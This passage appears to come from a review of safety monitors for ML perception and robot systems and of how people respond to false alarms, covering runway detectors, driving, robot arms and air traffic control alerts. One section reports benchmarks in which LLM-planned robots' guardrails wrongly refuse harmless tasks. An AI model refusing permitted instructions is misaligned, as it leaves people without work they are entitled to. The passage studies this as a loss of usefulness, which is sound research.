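| Severe fog | 29.3 | 28.1 / 66.6 | 8.0 / 9.0 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 / 13.4 | 6.2 / 10.8 |

The training-data check rejected nearly all noisy images, so it missed almost no errors in them. In five of the 15 versions it rejected every image. This is sensible under severe noise, when the network was wrong four times out of five. Under mild noise, however, the network was still right on 68 percent of the images, and the check discarded all but a few of those correct outputs. With frosted blur of medium severity, the network's error rate nearly doubled, but the check rejected no more images than it had without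 corruption, and its rejections were justified less often than random ones would have been.

The check on internal values, which had been the best of the three on clean images, caught fewer than 5 of the 82 points of errors under severe noise. Noise that disturbs the network also disturbs this monitor. The monitor may also have nothing to examine if the noise prevents the network from finding a runway, because it checks the values behind each detection.

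Dario and colleagues regard a high rejection rate on corrupted images as acceptable because such corruption is rare. That seems right for a noisy camera in clear weather, but not for fog, because the pilots can't see through it either.

The experiment has other limits. Dario and colleagues scored each image separately, but an approach produces a stream of images, and an average rejection rate does not show whether rejections are scattered or come in long runs. When a single frame is rejected, the system can carry on with the position from a moment earlier, but a long run leaves it without guidance for seconds at a time. The monitors were deliberately simple, the network was small, and the test had no pilot who might have noticed a wrong position or coped with a missing one. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability with their monitors is too low for safety-critical use, and call this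 a major open problem for all three approaches.

### Cheap monitors that catch little

A monitor can easily achieve a low Availability Cost by rarely intervening. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, designed a monitor that people can read and check. It sorts driving conditions into ten groups by features such as weather, time of day, road type and image contrast, and a rule for each group predicts whether the object detector will be reliable. The rules predict unreliable detection in two groups, dark city streets on clear nights and overcast city streets by day. Salvi and colleagues compared this monitor with three standard learned classifiers and a random one on real photographs taken from cars.

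For errors of any kind, the random monitor had the highest Safety Gain of the five, at 0.202. Two of the classifiers had Safety Gains of 0.185 and 0.193, with slightly lower Availability Costs than the random monitor. The readable monitor had an Availability Cost of 0.014, compared with 0.236 for the random monitor, but its Safety Gain was only 0.018.

Salvi and colleagues then counted only hazardous errors, in which the detector overlooked a stopped car ahead. The readable monitor wrongly rejected 3.2 percent of images and had a Safety Gain of zero. A neural network caught most of the hazardous errors but wrongly rejected 77 percent of images. Salvi and colleagues argue that their monitor had little hazard left to remove because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable. They conclude that it protects against overlooking a stopped car without reducing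 availability. The claim about availability has some support, but a monitor with zero Safety Gain provided no protection in this test.

The test could not have shown much either way, because hazardous errors occurred on only around a dozen of about 2,300 images, or roughly half a percent. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should also add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but for errors of any kind the totals range from 0.396 to 0.475. Small differences between the monitors therefore mean little.

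Few tests include a random monitor, though it is a valuable comparison. Guerin and colleagues' 2022 paper also has an experiment on small photographs of animals and vehicles, some with altered lighting. The classifier was wrong on about 32.5 percent of them. One monitor, which used the classifier's internal features, had a Safety Gain of 0.074 and an Availability Cost of 0.154. Therefore, 32.5 percent of its rejections were justified, the same rate expected from rejecting images at random.

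### Checking a rule over time

Salvi and colleagues' stopped-car example also shows why single images are a poor guide to danger. In their design, software tracks each object from frame to frame and loses it only after nine consecutive missed detections. They calculate that a crash follows after five more misses. An isolated miss does no harm, and a monitor that reacts to it stops the car unnecessarily.

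A monitor can instead check whether the output has been good enough over a period. Yang and Wang (2025, *Taming Silent Failures*) wrote a rule for a simulated car that requires the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. They turned the rule into a small program that uses less than 0.1 percent as much processor time as the network it monitors.

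The test used 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network failed in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor raised an alert in 29 of those. In the other two, the network had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence, and the rule did not cover that mistake. The monitor gave no false alarms in the ordinary runs.

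These results look far better than those for the runway detector, but the two tests measure different things. Yang and Wang defined a failure as a violation of the same rule that the monitor checks. The result of 29 out of 31 therefore shows mainly that the monitor applies its rule correctly, and is weak evidence that the rule picks out dangerous situations. In one of the failures it caught, a mailbox briefly hid part of a pedestrian walking on the pavement, and the network's confidence dropped for three frames, though it never stopped detecting the pedestrian. An emergency stop, one of the fallbacks Yang and Wang suggest, would probably have counted as needless in a test that measured prevented accidents.

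Yang and Wang recorded no false alarms in 100 runs, but they calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent, or about one run in 28. They give no false-alarm figure for the 69 difficult runs in which the network did not fail, although false alarms are most likely in bad weather and poor light. The test also ended at the alert, so it does not show what would have happened to the car.

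### When stopping a robot costs more than it saves

A robot arm can usually stop safely, but stopping still wastes time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured how much, using simulated arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They saved the state of the simulation at regular points during each attempt at a task, so that they could return to any point and compare what happened if the robot carried on with what happened if it tried to recover. They ran 1,562 attempts and 128,340 continuations from the saved points. They used the recorded times to calculate how much time the robot would lose under a third option, stopping and starting again.

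In their accounting, resetting the robot costs 1 unit and a typical successful attempt costs 0.1 units of time. One of their monitors raises an alarm when the robot's hand has hardly moved for a while. The sums for this monitor, per 100 attempts, go as follows:

- About 13.7 attempts fail, and the monitor catches 12.1 of them. It does so on average at step 133 of 220, so each early stop saves 87 steps, worth 0.09 units. The total saving is about 1.1 units.
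- About 86.3 attempts would succeed. A false alarm in one of these costs about 1.24 units, for the reset and the new attempt, less the time saved by abandoning the old one.
- The saving of 1.1 units therefore pays for fewer than one false alarm, or 1.01 percent of the successful attempts.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the monitor to give false alarms in 5 percent of successful attempts. On new data the rate was 7.25 percent, about seven times what the robot could tolerate. Even with an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the robot could tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3 percent, depending on the robot model and on when the false alarms came.

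The usual measures of detection would not have revealed this. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied five of them to 15 combinations of monitor and test set, and the measure favoured the monitor in 61 of the 75 cases. Yet in none of the 15 combinations did using the monitor clearly reduce losses compared with never intervening. One reason for the discrepancy is that every failed attempt ran until time was up, so a score based only on the length of the attempt could separate failures from successes perfectly. Thresholds also transferred badly to new tasks, where one monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5 percent averaged 26.5 percent.

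False alarms did less harm when an alarm triggered a short recovery routine (freeze, put down anything the robot is holding, draw back and try again) instead of a full reset. This cut the overhead of using the monitors by a factor of between 3.1 and 13.4, but still no monitor showed a clear net benefit on the two main robot models. For one of these models, 14 of 66 failed attempts contained a point from which carrying on had a reasonable chance of success. Adding the recovery routine raised the number to 34. But a recovery action can also spoil an attempt that would otherwise have worked. On a deliberately weakened version of the same model, 50 of 51 failed attempts contained a point with a reasonable chance of success if the robot carried on, compared with 43 if it used the routine.

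These figures concern lost time and are not a case against safety stops. A failure in this simulation means only that the robot ran out of time. If a failure could crush someone's hand, catching it would be worth much more than 0.09 units and would justify far more false alarms. The failure rate also matters, since one monitor did save money in three of six tests on weakened robots that failed more often. The costs were assumed, and the simulation left out damage to real hardware.

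*ReAP* (2026) describes a monitor that combines signs that a failure is happening with a prediction of what the robot's next action will lead to. In tests on physical robots, its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures it flags and the share of successes it leaves alone, was 0.713 for folding cloth, 0.800 for picking up cubes and 0.900 for stacking plates. Six rival monitors scored between 0.513 and 0.893. If the 0.900 score reflects equal rates of missed failures and false alarms, the monitor interrupts one successful attempt in ten. That would be far too many for the simulated arms, but these robots failed in 25 to 50 percent of attempts, so each alarm was much more likely to be correct.

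### Robots that refuse harmless instructions

Some robots use a large language model to plan how to carry out instructions given in ordinary language. Designers add safety filters, often called guardrails, that examine the instruction, the camera image or the plan and block anything that looks dangerous. Here a false rejection means that the robot refuses to do something harmless.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measures these refusals by giving safe tasks to simulated robots with various filters. The best filter, which checked both text and images, wrongly blocked 1.67 percent of the tasks. The next two blocked 2.68 and 3.36 percent. At a rate of 1.67 percent, a household robot given 20 harmless instructions a day would refuse about one every three days. Robots generally completed fewer safe tasks when their filters wrongly blocked more of them, which suggests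 that filters make robots less useful mainly by blocking too much. *RoboSafe* (2025) also measures both how often a robot with its filter completes ordinary tasks and how often it refuses dangerous ones.

Both benchmarks treat a wrongful refusal as a loss of usefulness. This is reasonable if the robot refuses to fetch a cup, but refusing to turn off a stove would be a hazard, and a completion rate counts both refusals the same way. Guerin and colleagues made the same simplification when they scored each landing zone separately, which made the drone's monitor look so good.

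*CATWAY* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a filter that can act, refuse or ask the person what they meant, depending on how serious each possible mistake would be. It criticises earlier robot filters for using thresholds that don't take this into account. It also points out that a recent benchmark counts asking and refusing as the same outcome, although a question may delay the task by only a few seconds. *CATWAY* cites evidence that equivalent phrasings of a request can change how often a system acts on it by tens of percentage points. A filter's rate of wrongful refusals on one set of test instructions may therefore poorly predict its rate with people who phrase their requests differently.

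## Experiments on how people respond to false alarms and lost guidance

Unlike a simulated robot arm, people who experience repeated false alarms start to respond later, check before they act, or ignore the alarm altogether. They respond to true alarms the same way, because they usually cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect and have studied it mostly with simulated alarms that use no machine learning, where the experimenter decides in advance when the alarm will be wrong.

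### Compliance and reliance

An alarm affects people both when it sounds and when it is silent. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. For example, a driver who brakes when a collision warning sounds is complying with it, and one who glances at a map because the warning is silent is relying on it.

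In theory, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are true), and reliance on the negative predictive value (the share of silences during which there is no danger). False alarms would then reduce compliance but not reliance, and misses would reduce reliance but not compliance.

Suppressing warnings by raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. If the theory holds, people will respond more readily to the remaining alarms but spend more time watching for dangers that no longer trigger one. If they don't notice the misses, they will keep relying on the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety, even though it has become less reliable.

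### How people answer an alarm that is often false

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate at which they expected them to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10 percent answered all of the alarms or none. Schuler (2024), in the dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, adds that this smaller group ignored the alarm that was right 25 percent of the time and followed the one that was right 75 percent of the time.

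Probability matching is a poor strategy unless people can tell which alarms are true. Suppose 75 percent of alarms are true and someone answers 75 percent of them at random. They are right 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), but would be right 75 percent of the time if they answered every alarm. When 25 percent of alarms are true, a person who matches at random ignores three out of four real emergencies.

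People respond to alarms differently when they can verify them. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in a simulated chemical plant, where between 10 and 90 percent of alarms were true. When participants could not verify an alarm, most either followed at least 90 percent of alarms or ignored at least 90 percent. They ignored that many only when half or fewer were true. When participants could look at the underlying data, these all-or-nothing responses mostly disappeared, except with the least reliable alarms.

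These results seem to conflict with the finding that 90 percent of students matched probabilities. This may be partly because both experiments scored each session as a whole. As Schuler points out, a participant who follows every alarm for the first tenth of a session and then ignores the rest would count as having a mixed strategy. Similarly, someone who gives up on an alarm halfway through could look like a probability matcher.

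Schuler combined data from 22 studies in which people also had a second task. For every 10-point rise in the share of alarms that were true, the rate at which people followed alarms without checking rose by about 7 points, and the rate at which they checked fell by about 5. The two rates were equal when about 70 percent of alarms were true. For silences, they were equal when about 60 percent were correct. The rates of checking are uncertain because only three articles reported them for alarms and only two for silences.

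Checking an unreliable alarm is sensible if there is time. But when about two seconds remain on an approach, a crew that has learned to verify every alert may spend all of that time checking.

### Do false alarms do more damage than misses?

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the theory with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting ball in place while watching a gauge. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read. Students had to work out its value, decide whether it lay within a range such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, and press a key if it did not. There were 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and the gauge left its range in half of them.

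One group had no alarm and another had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60 percent of trials. In one of these groups all 32 errors were false alarms, and in the other all 32 were misses. Students knew which kind of error to expect.

| Alarm | Tracking error | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) | Response time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
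| None | 131 | 3.03 | 0.82 |
| Always right | 98 | 3.20 | 0.42 |
| 32 false alarms | 243 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| 32 misses | 182 | 2.61 | 0.88 |

Dixon and colleagues' text assigns the first two tracking figures to the opposite groups, but this must be a mistake, because they conclude that the perfect alarm tended to help.

The researchers measured tracking only before any failure or alert, so the tracking error shows how much attention the gauge took while the alarm was silent. One group's alarm gave false alerts but never missed a failure, so its silence always meant that all was well. These students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, but their tracking error was about two and a half times that of the group with the perfect alarm. False alarms had therefore reduced reliance as well as compliance. Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose alarm missed failures responded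 to its true alerts in 0.37 seconds, compared with 1.69 seconds for students whose alarm gave false alerts.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the FAA, reports the effects of alarms on performance as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. A value of 0.8 is large. Compared with having no alarm, the study reports effects of −2.23 and −2.37 on two measures of performance for the false-alarm-prone alarm, and −1.01 and 0.37 for the miss-prone alarm.

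The comparison between the two alarms was uneven, though, because one sounded 72 times and the other 8 times. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that the interruptions themselves may have disrupted the tracking. They also suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and so come to distrust the whole system. Each group had only eight students, and the difference in tracking error between the two unreliable alarms was not statistically significant.

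Eye movements support parts of both accounts. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), participants flew a simulated drone and searched the ground for targets while an alarm monitored the aircraft. An alarm that was 60 percent reliable and prone to misses drew their eyes away from the search. One that was equally reliable but prone to false alarms delayed their shift of attention to the gauges after an alert. This fits the theory, but Dixon and colleagues point out that the false alarms in this study also drew attention from the other tasks to the raw data. Schuler also counts Meyer and colleagues' experiment among the studies in which false alarms affected more than compliance.

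Other experiments suggest that misses are the greater problem. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, found that a system prone to misses hurt performance and that a setting with four false alarms for every miss helped. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which reducing the share of alarms that were true from 90 to 70 percent cut unchecked compliance by roughly a quarter. Reducing the share of silences that were correct from 98 to 93 percent cut unchecked reliance by the same amount, so people reacted to a much smaller decline when it involved misses. In Schuler's own experiments, participants adjusted their responses to alarms and to silences independently, as the theory predicts.

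These results show that false alarms can make people watch a system more closely even while it is silent, which takes time from other work. A designer who counts only the seconds spent on each false alarm will underestimate the total time lost. The results do not justify a general rule that false alarms are worse.

### The 70 percent figure

An unreliable aid can be worse than no aid, even though people are free to ignore it, because it interrupts them and takes up their attention. Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to find the reliability below which this happens. They defined reliability as the share of all events that the aid classifies correctly, counting correct silences as well as correct alerts. According to Rein and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies, scored each by whether people performed significantly better or worse with the aid than without it,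 and fitted a straight line through the scores. The line crossed zero, the point where the aid neither helped nor hurt, at 70 percent reliability, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77 percent.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2012 with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their line was

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

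which crosses zero at 65 percent. That is close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent. In only two of the 12 studies did anyone do worse with the aid than without it. The same research group produced both, using very similar tasks, and one was the experiment with the joystick and gauge. Without these two studies, there would be no crossing point at all.

Rein and colleagues' data suggest that the benefit of an alerting aid depends more on whether people have other tasks than on how accurate the alerts are. The aided task was the participants' only task in 19 of the 34 comparisons, and the aid helped in all 19. All nine negative effects came from experiments in which participants had several tasks at once. In one visual search experiment, only 23 percent of the alerts were true, yet the effects of the aid were large and positive (1.02 and 1.84). Across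 all the studies, the share of true alerts was not reliably related to the benefit of the aid. A higher false-alarm rate went with a smaller benefit, but removing four data points reversed the relationship.

The definition of reliability also causes a problem when danger is rare. If one event in 10,000 is dangerous, an alarm that never sounds is 99.99 percent reliable. Rein and colleagues had this problem when they applied their result to software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The software's reliability was above 72 percent when they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had correctly left unflagged, and below 39 percent when they counted none of them. Whether it passed therefore depended on how many of these pairs they counted.

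In every study behind the 70 percent figure, people could also see the raw data. The figure compares an aid with a person who can do the job unaided, so it has little bearing on a pilot in cloud who cannot see the runway. There is almost no support for using 70 percent as a general limit for safety-critical systems. The research would be better used to test a particular aid against no aid, with users under their normal workload.

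### One failure a minute

The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment saw about one failure a minute for 40 minutes. After each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether they had been right, so they had plenty of evidence about how reliable their alarm was. By contrast, a pilot may go a whole career without hearing a true terrain warning.

Frequent failures keep people alert. The students whose alarm missed 32 failures knew to expect misses, and they detected 95 percent of those failures themselves. People who have relied on an alarm's silence for years would probably detect far fewer, so such experiments may understate the danger of suppressing a warning.

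People also take time to learn how far to trust an aid, even with frequent feedback. Schuler describes a maritime simulation by Hutchinson and colleagues (2023) in which the aid was right either 60 or 90 percent of the time. Participants used it too little at first and were slow to adjust. An operator who sees a real failure once in several years gets hardly any feedback to learn from.

An alarm's share of true alerts also has to be judged against how often failures occur. In the joystick experiment, 56 percent of the alerts from the false-alarm-prone alarm were true, compared with 1 percent in the earlier worked example. But the gauge failed in half of all trials, so an alert raised the probability of a failure only from 50 to 56 percent, whereas an alert in the worked example raised it a hundredfold. The students had good reason to distrust their alarm, and their response does not show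 that people would be equally right, or equally likely, to distrust a sensitive detector of rare dangers.

Errors in such experiments also occur at random, whereas fog can obscure the view of a camera and the person checking it at the same time. Experiments with a readable gauge therefore test false alarms under fairly favourable conditions. The stakes are also low. Dixon and colleagues paid their students 9 dollars an hour plus bonuses, and the students lost very little by ignoring a true alarm. Real operators might take alarms more seriously, or they might grow more used to ignoring them over thousands of uneventful hours.

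### When guidance disappears

A person who has to take over from an automated system needs to do several things in a short time:

1. Notice that the guidance has gone. A blank display is easier to spot than a frozen value, and a suppressed warning looks exactly like the ordinary silence of a working alarm.
2. Find the cause. The sensor may have failed, the conditions may be outside the design limits, or the monitor may have rejected a correct output, and each of these affects what else the person can trust.
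3. Rebuild a picture of the situation, including the machine's position and speed and any hazards nearby.
4. Choose an action and carry it out.

People do not always follow this order. A pilot close to the ground may climb first and look for the cause later. But the steps still take time. If they took ten seconds, an aircraft approaching at 130 knots would cover about 670 metres and, on a 3-degree path, descend about 35 metres.

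The more work automation has been doing, the harder it may be for people to cope when they lose it. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. The main evidence for this lumberjack effect is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defends the effect against later criticism.

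The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. A system ranked higher if it did more of the work at any stage, or if it chose or carried out actions as well as gathering and analysing information. The meta-analysis then correlated this ranking with people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. While the automation worked, the average correlation over 16 experiments was 0.51, so people did better with more automation. In the nine experiments that measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation broke down, the average correlation was −0.34, so people who had lost more automation tended to do worse. Five of the nine showed this pattern, and the others showed little or no effect or the reverse.

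Part of the reason may be that people with more automation are less aware of what is going on. Across eleven experiments, the average correlation between the amount of automation and awareness was −0.29. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

The largest effect appeared in experiments that compared automation that only provides information with automation that also chooses the action. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, which would suggest that losing a system that recommends or takes actions is far more dangerous than losing one that only describes the situation. This result is plausible but needs independent confirmation. It appears to rest on just two of the six experiments that made the comparison, both carried out by the Berlin research group that led the meta-analysis, because the other four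 did not test performance after a breakdown.

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to experienced crews. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the lumberjack effect with expert operators doing realistic work in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply that weaknesses in the simulation's design and measures kept it from being a proper test. The effect has reasonable support in simplified tasks performed mainly by novices, but its size in a real control room is unknown.

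Loss of guidance is also difficult to study because participants start watching for failures after the first one. Each person therefore provides only one measurement of how people respond to an unexpected failure. Experiments with many failures per person measure how well people cope with failures they expect.

The meta-analysis recommends that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a poor takeover from automation would have serious consequences. This gives up some of the benefit of automation in normal operation, and the researchers found no intermediate level of automation that avoided the trade-off. Training people with practice automation failures might also help. Earlier research had found that such practice affects how people perform with automation, but none of the 18 experiments included it.

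### Graded alarms and explanations

An alarm can be designed to indicate how likely the danger is, instead of being only on or off. A graded or likelihood alarm might have separate signals for a possible and a probable collision. Similarly, a monitor could mark a runway position as doubtful instead of removing it from the display.

The experiments offer only modest support for graded alarms. Schuler describes a study by Sorkin and colleagues (1988) that compared ordinary alarms with graded alarms that had four levels. Six students completed about 8,000 trials while also tracking a target with a joystick. The graded alarm helped only when the tracking was difficult. In a radar simulation by Fletcher and colleagues (2017), a graded alarm did not make people better at identifying possible enemy submarines, but it changed how readily they reported one and where they directed their attention.

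Another approach is to tell people how reliable an alarm is, and the form of that information seems to matter. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told participants what share of failures their aid detected and how often it was correctly silent, but performance did not improve. When Wang and colleagues (2009) told participants how often a combat identification aid's signals were correct, participants relied on the aid more appropriately.

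A likely explanation is that someone who hears an alarm needs to know what share of alerts are true, and most people cannot work this out from detection rates. Schuler cites an experiment in which 48 physicians tried to calculate the chance that a patient with a positive test was ill. They were right in 10 percent of cases when given probabilities and in 46 percent when given counts of patients. A display that reads "8 of the last 10 alerts were true" may therefore be more useful than one that gives a detection rate of 99 percent.

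Even useful information has little effect once people have their own experience. Participants in Schuler's work who received likelihood information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those who did not. In a warehouse simulation by Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), false statements about an aid's reliability had no effect on compliance or reliance over two to four days. Such information should matter more when failures are rare, because people have little experience to correct it, but an experiment with frequent failures cannot confirm this.

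Explaining why an output has disappeared could help people find the cause faster. Wickens reports benefits from transparency, which means showing people how an automated system works or reaches its results. That experiment used an imperfect aid that proposed ways for air traffic controllers to resolve conflicts between aircraft, so the controllers could compare its reasons with its advice. They could not do this if a monitor had withheld the advice. A person who has just lost guidance must also read the explanation while taking over the task. A message that the image was unusual compared with the training data would be accurate but of little use to a pilot, who needs to know which guidance has gone and which instruments still work.

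## Operating records from air traffic control, cockpits and roads

Air traffic controllers, pilots and drivers encounter failures much less often than the students in the laboratory, but the stakes are far higher. Radar tracks, voice recordings and complaint files show how these people and their machines behave in real operations. However, researchers cannot control the conditions, and it is often hard to tell afterwards whether an alarm was needed.

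### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Conflict alert software projects the paths of two aircraft and warns the controller if they are about to come closer than the rules allow, which is called a loss of separation. It applies fixed rules to radar data and uses no machine learning. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course and how long that took, and whether the aircraft lost separation.

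Forty-seven percent of these alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues found no more late or missing responses to true alerts at facilities with more false alerts, and no more losses of separation. They concluded that the cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts teach people to ignore a system, appeared to be absent.

By contrast, false alerts in Dixon and colleagues' joystick experiment made students much slower to respond to true ones. The share of true alerts does not explain the difference, because it was almost the same for the students' alarm (56 percent) and the controllers' (53 percent).

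A better explanation is that the controllers often already knew about the conflict. They watch the traffic continuously, and Wickens and colleagues found that they often acted before the alert came. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) found the same pattern in voice recordings. Of the aircraft in a conflict alert that received any instruction or advice from the controller, 67 percent had received it before the alert. The students, busy with a second task, relied far more on the alarm to know when to look.

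Controllers can also see why many alerts are unnecessary. Military aircraft flying in formation repeatedly set off the alert, but this gives a controller no reason to distrust an alert about two airliners. The students' false alarms came at random, so each one gave them reason to distrust all the alarms. Controllers also have a formal duty to evaluate every conflict alert without delay.

The result is weaker evidence about trust than it first appears. A controller who ignored every alert but scanned the radar well would leave much the same record as one who took every alert seriously. The cry-wolf effect matters most when the controller has overlooked a conflict and only the alert can reveal it. Such cases are rare, and an average over hundreds of alerts could easily hide them. The comparison also covers only five facilities, which may have differed in traffic and experience as well as in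 false alerts.

US accident investigators identified 11 accidents between 2002 and 2006 in which controllers did not notice a conflict or low-altitude alert or did not act on it properly. Allendoerfer and colleagues, who began their study after this finding, suggest that frequent unnecessary alerts may have contributed, but they could not confirm this with their own data.

### How many of the alerts were unnecessary?

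Allendoerfer and colleagues matched 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude alerts with recordings of what controllers said at the time. Low-altitude alerts, which also come from conventional software, warn that an aircraft is heading below the minimum safe altitude for its area. The alerts came from 5 en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and 17 terminal facilities, which handle them near airports.

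| Alert | No response from the controller | Estimated share that told the controller nothing useful |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict, en route | 62% | 87% |
| Conflict, terminal | 44% | 81% |
| Low altitude, en route | 91% | 97% |
| Low altitude, terminal | 61% | 87% |

The higher estimates also include alerts that came after the controller had already acted. For en-route conflicts, 62 percent of alerts had no response, and adding 67 percent of the remaining 38 percent gives 87 percent. This is fairly rough, because the 67 percent is a share of aircraft, not alerts, and combines en-route and terminal traffic. A controller who mentioned the other aircraft to a pilot a minute and a half earlier might also benefit from a reminder. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) gives only the lower figures as the share of unnecessary alerts.

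Most of these alerts were probably nuisance alerts. Of the aircraft in en-route conflict alerts, 52 percent were on military, training or similar flights, many with arrangements agreed in advance. About 31 percent of en-route conflict alerts lasted 12 seconds or less. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that it takes at least 20 seconds for a controller to recognise an alert and speak to the pilot and for the aircraft to respond, so the controller's response could not have ended these short alerts. When an alert came before the controller had acted, the controller typically waited 88 seconds before issuing an instruction to turn or change altitude.

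These records do not show what would have happened without the alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues counted an alert as a nuisance if the controller did not respond and no operational error (an official breach of the separation rules) followed. No error followed any of the 1,573 conflict alerts and 480 low-altitude alerts in their larger sample, so every unanswered alert counted as a nuisance. When a controller did act, the action might have prevented a collision, or the aircraft might have stayed apart anyway. Allendoerfer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not know what a controller was aware of at the time, and that an alert that is a nuisance to one controller may be necessary for another.

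The false-alert rate depends heavily on the definition used, since 47 percent of alerts did not correctly predict a loss of separation, but as many as 87 percent told the controller nothing useful. Allendoerfer and colleagues compare their figures with the 70 percent rule for alerting aids, but the comparison does not work because their figures leave out the times when the system was correctly silent.

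False-alarm rates can be much higher. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 short-term conflict alerts over 11 months in the upper airspace of western Africa. Expert reviewers classed 313 of them, or more than 99 percent, as false. According to the paper, the controllers had other tools that worked accurately, including one that checks flight plans for conflicts and another that detects departures from the cleared altitude. They therefore did not depend on the alert to anticipate conflicts. But if those tools had missed a conflict, the controllers would have had little reason to believe the alert.

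### Suppressing an alert without losing it

US controllers can suppress individual alerts manually, and their facilities can set up zones where alerts do not appear. In 2000, accident investigators recommended that the FAA shrink the zones that suppress low-altitude alerts. Some supervisors and controllers are reluctant to suppress alerts because they fear being blamed if an error follows. Allendoerfer and colleagues accept that a missed danger is far worse than a false alarm, but argue that when most alerts are nuisances, leaving them all on may be the greater risk.

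In one of their recordings, a pilot asked why flying a published approach correctly had triggered several low-altitude alerts. The controller replied that the minimum altitudes in the computer were probably wrong for that area, that controllers had to pass on the alerts anyway, and that nobody knew when the altitudes would be corrected. Correcting the altitudes would have spared the crews these nuisance alerts and, unlike suppressing the alerts, kept the protection.

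Allendoerfer and colleagues propose that suppression work like the snooze button on an alarm clock. A controller could silence an alert predicting a loss of separation in 75 seconds, but the alert would return if the aircraft were still in conflict 20 seconds later, or once the predicted time fell to 45 seconds. An alert that already met the 45-second limit when it first appeared could not be suppressed. A zone could similarly delay an alert, so that for two aircraft landing on parallel runways, the system would hold it back at 75 seconds and give it at 25.

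This is safer than suppressing an alert, but it uses up time. If the controller, pilot and aircraft together need at least 20 seconds to respond, an alert at 25 seconds leaves a margin of 5 seconds at most. The margin before a collision is larger, because aircraft lose separation before they collide, but a controller who first has to work out what is wrong could easily use it up. More zones also create more chances to select the wrong one and silence alerts that the controllers wanted.

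### How often pilots follow collision-avoidance advisories

If controllers fail to keep two aircraft apart, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on board provides a further defence. It tracks other aircraft through their transponders, the radio units that report altitude and identity, and uses conventional logic without machine learning. A traffic advisory alerts the crew to a nearby aircraft. If the danger increases, a resolution advisory gives an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". On most aircraft a pilot has to carry out the instruction, so an advisory that the crew does not follow gives no more protection than one the system withheld.

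Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They found 1,176 initial resolution advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds and could judge the response to all but 144 of them. Their first method compared the aircraft's vertical speed at fixed times with the speed the advisory required.

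| Response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds | After 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% | 58% |
| Right direction but too weak | 24% | 17% | 11% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 11% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 20% |

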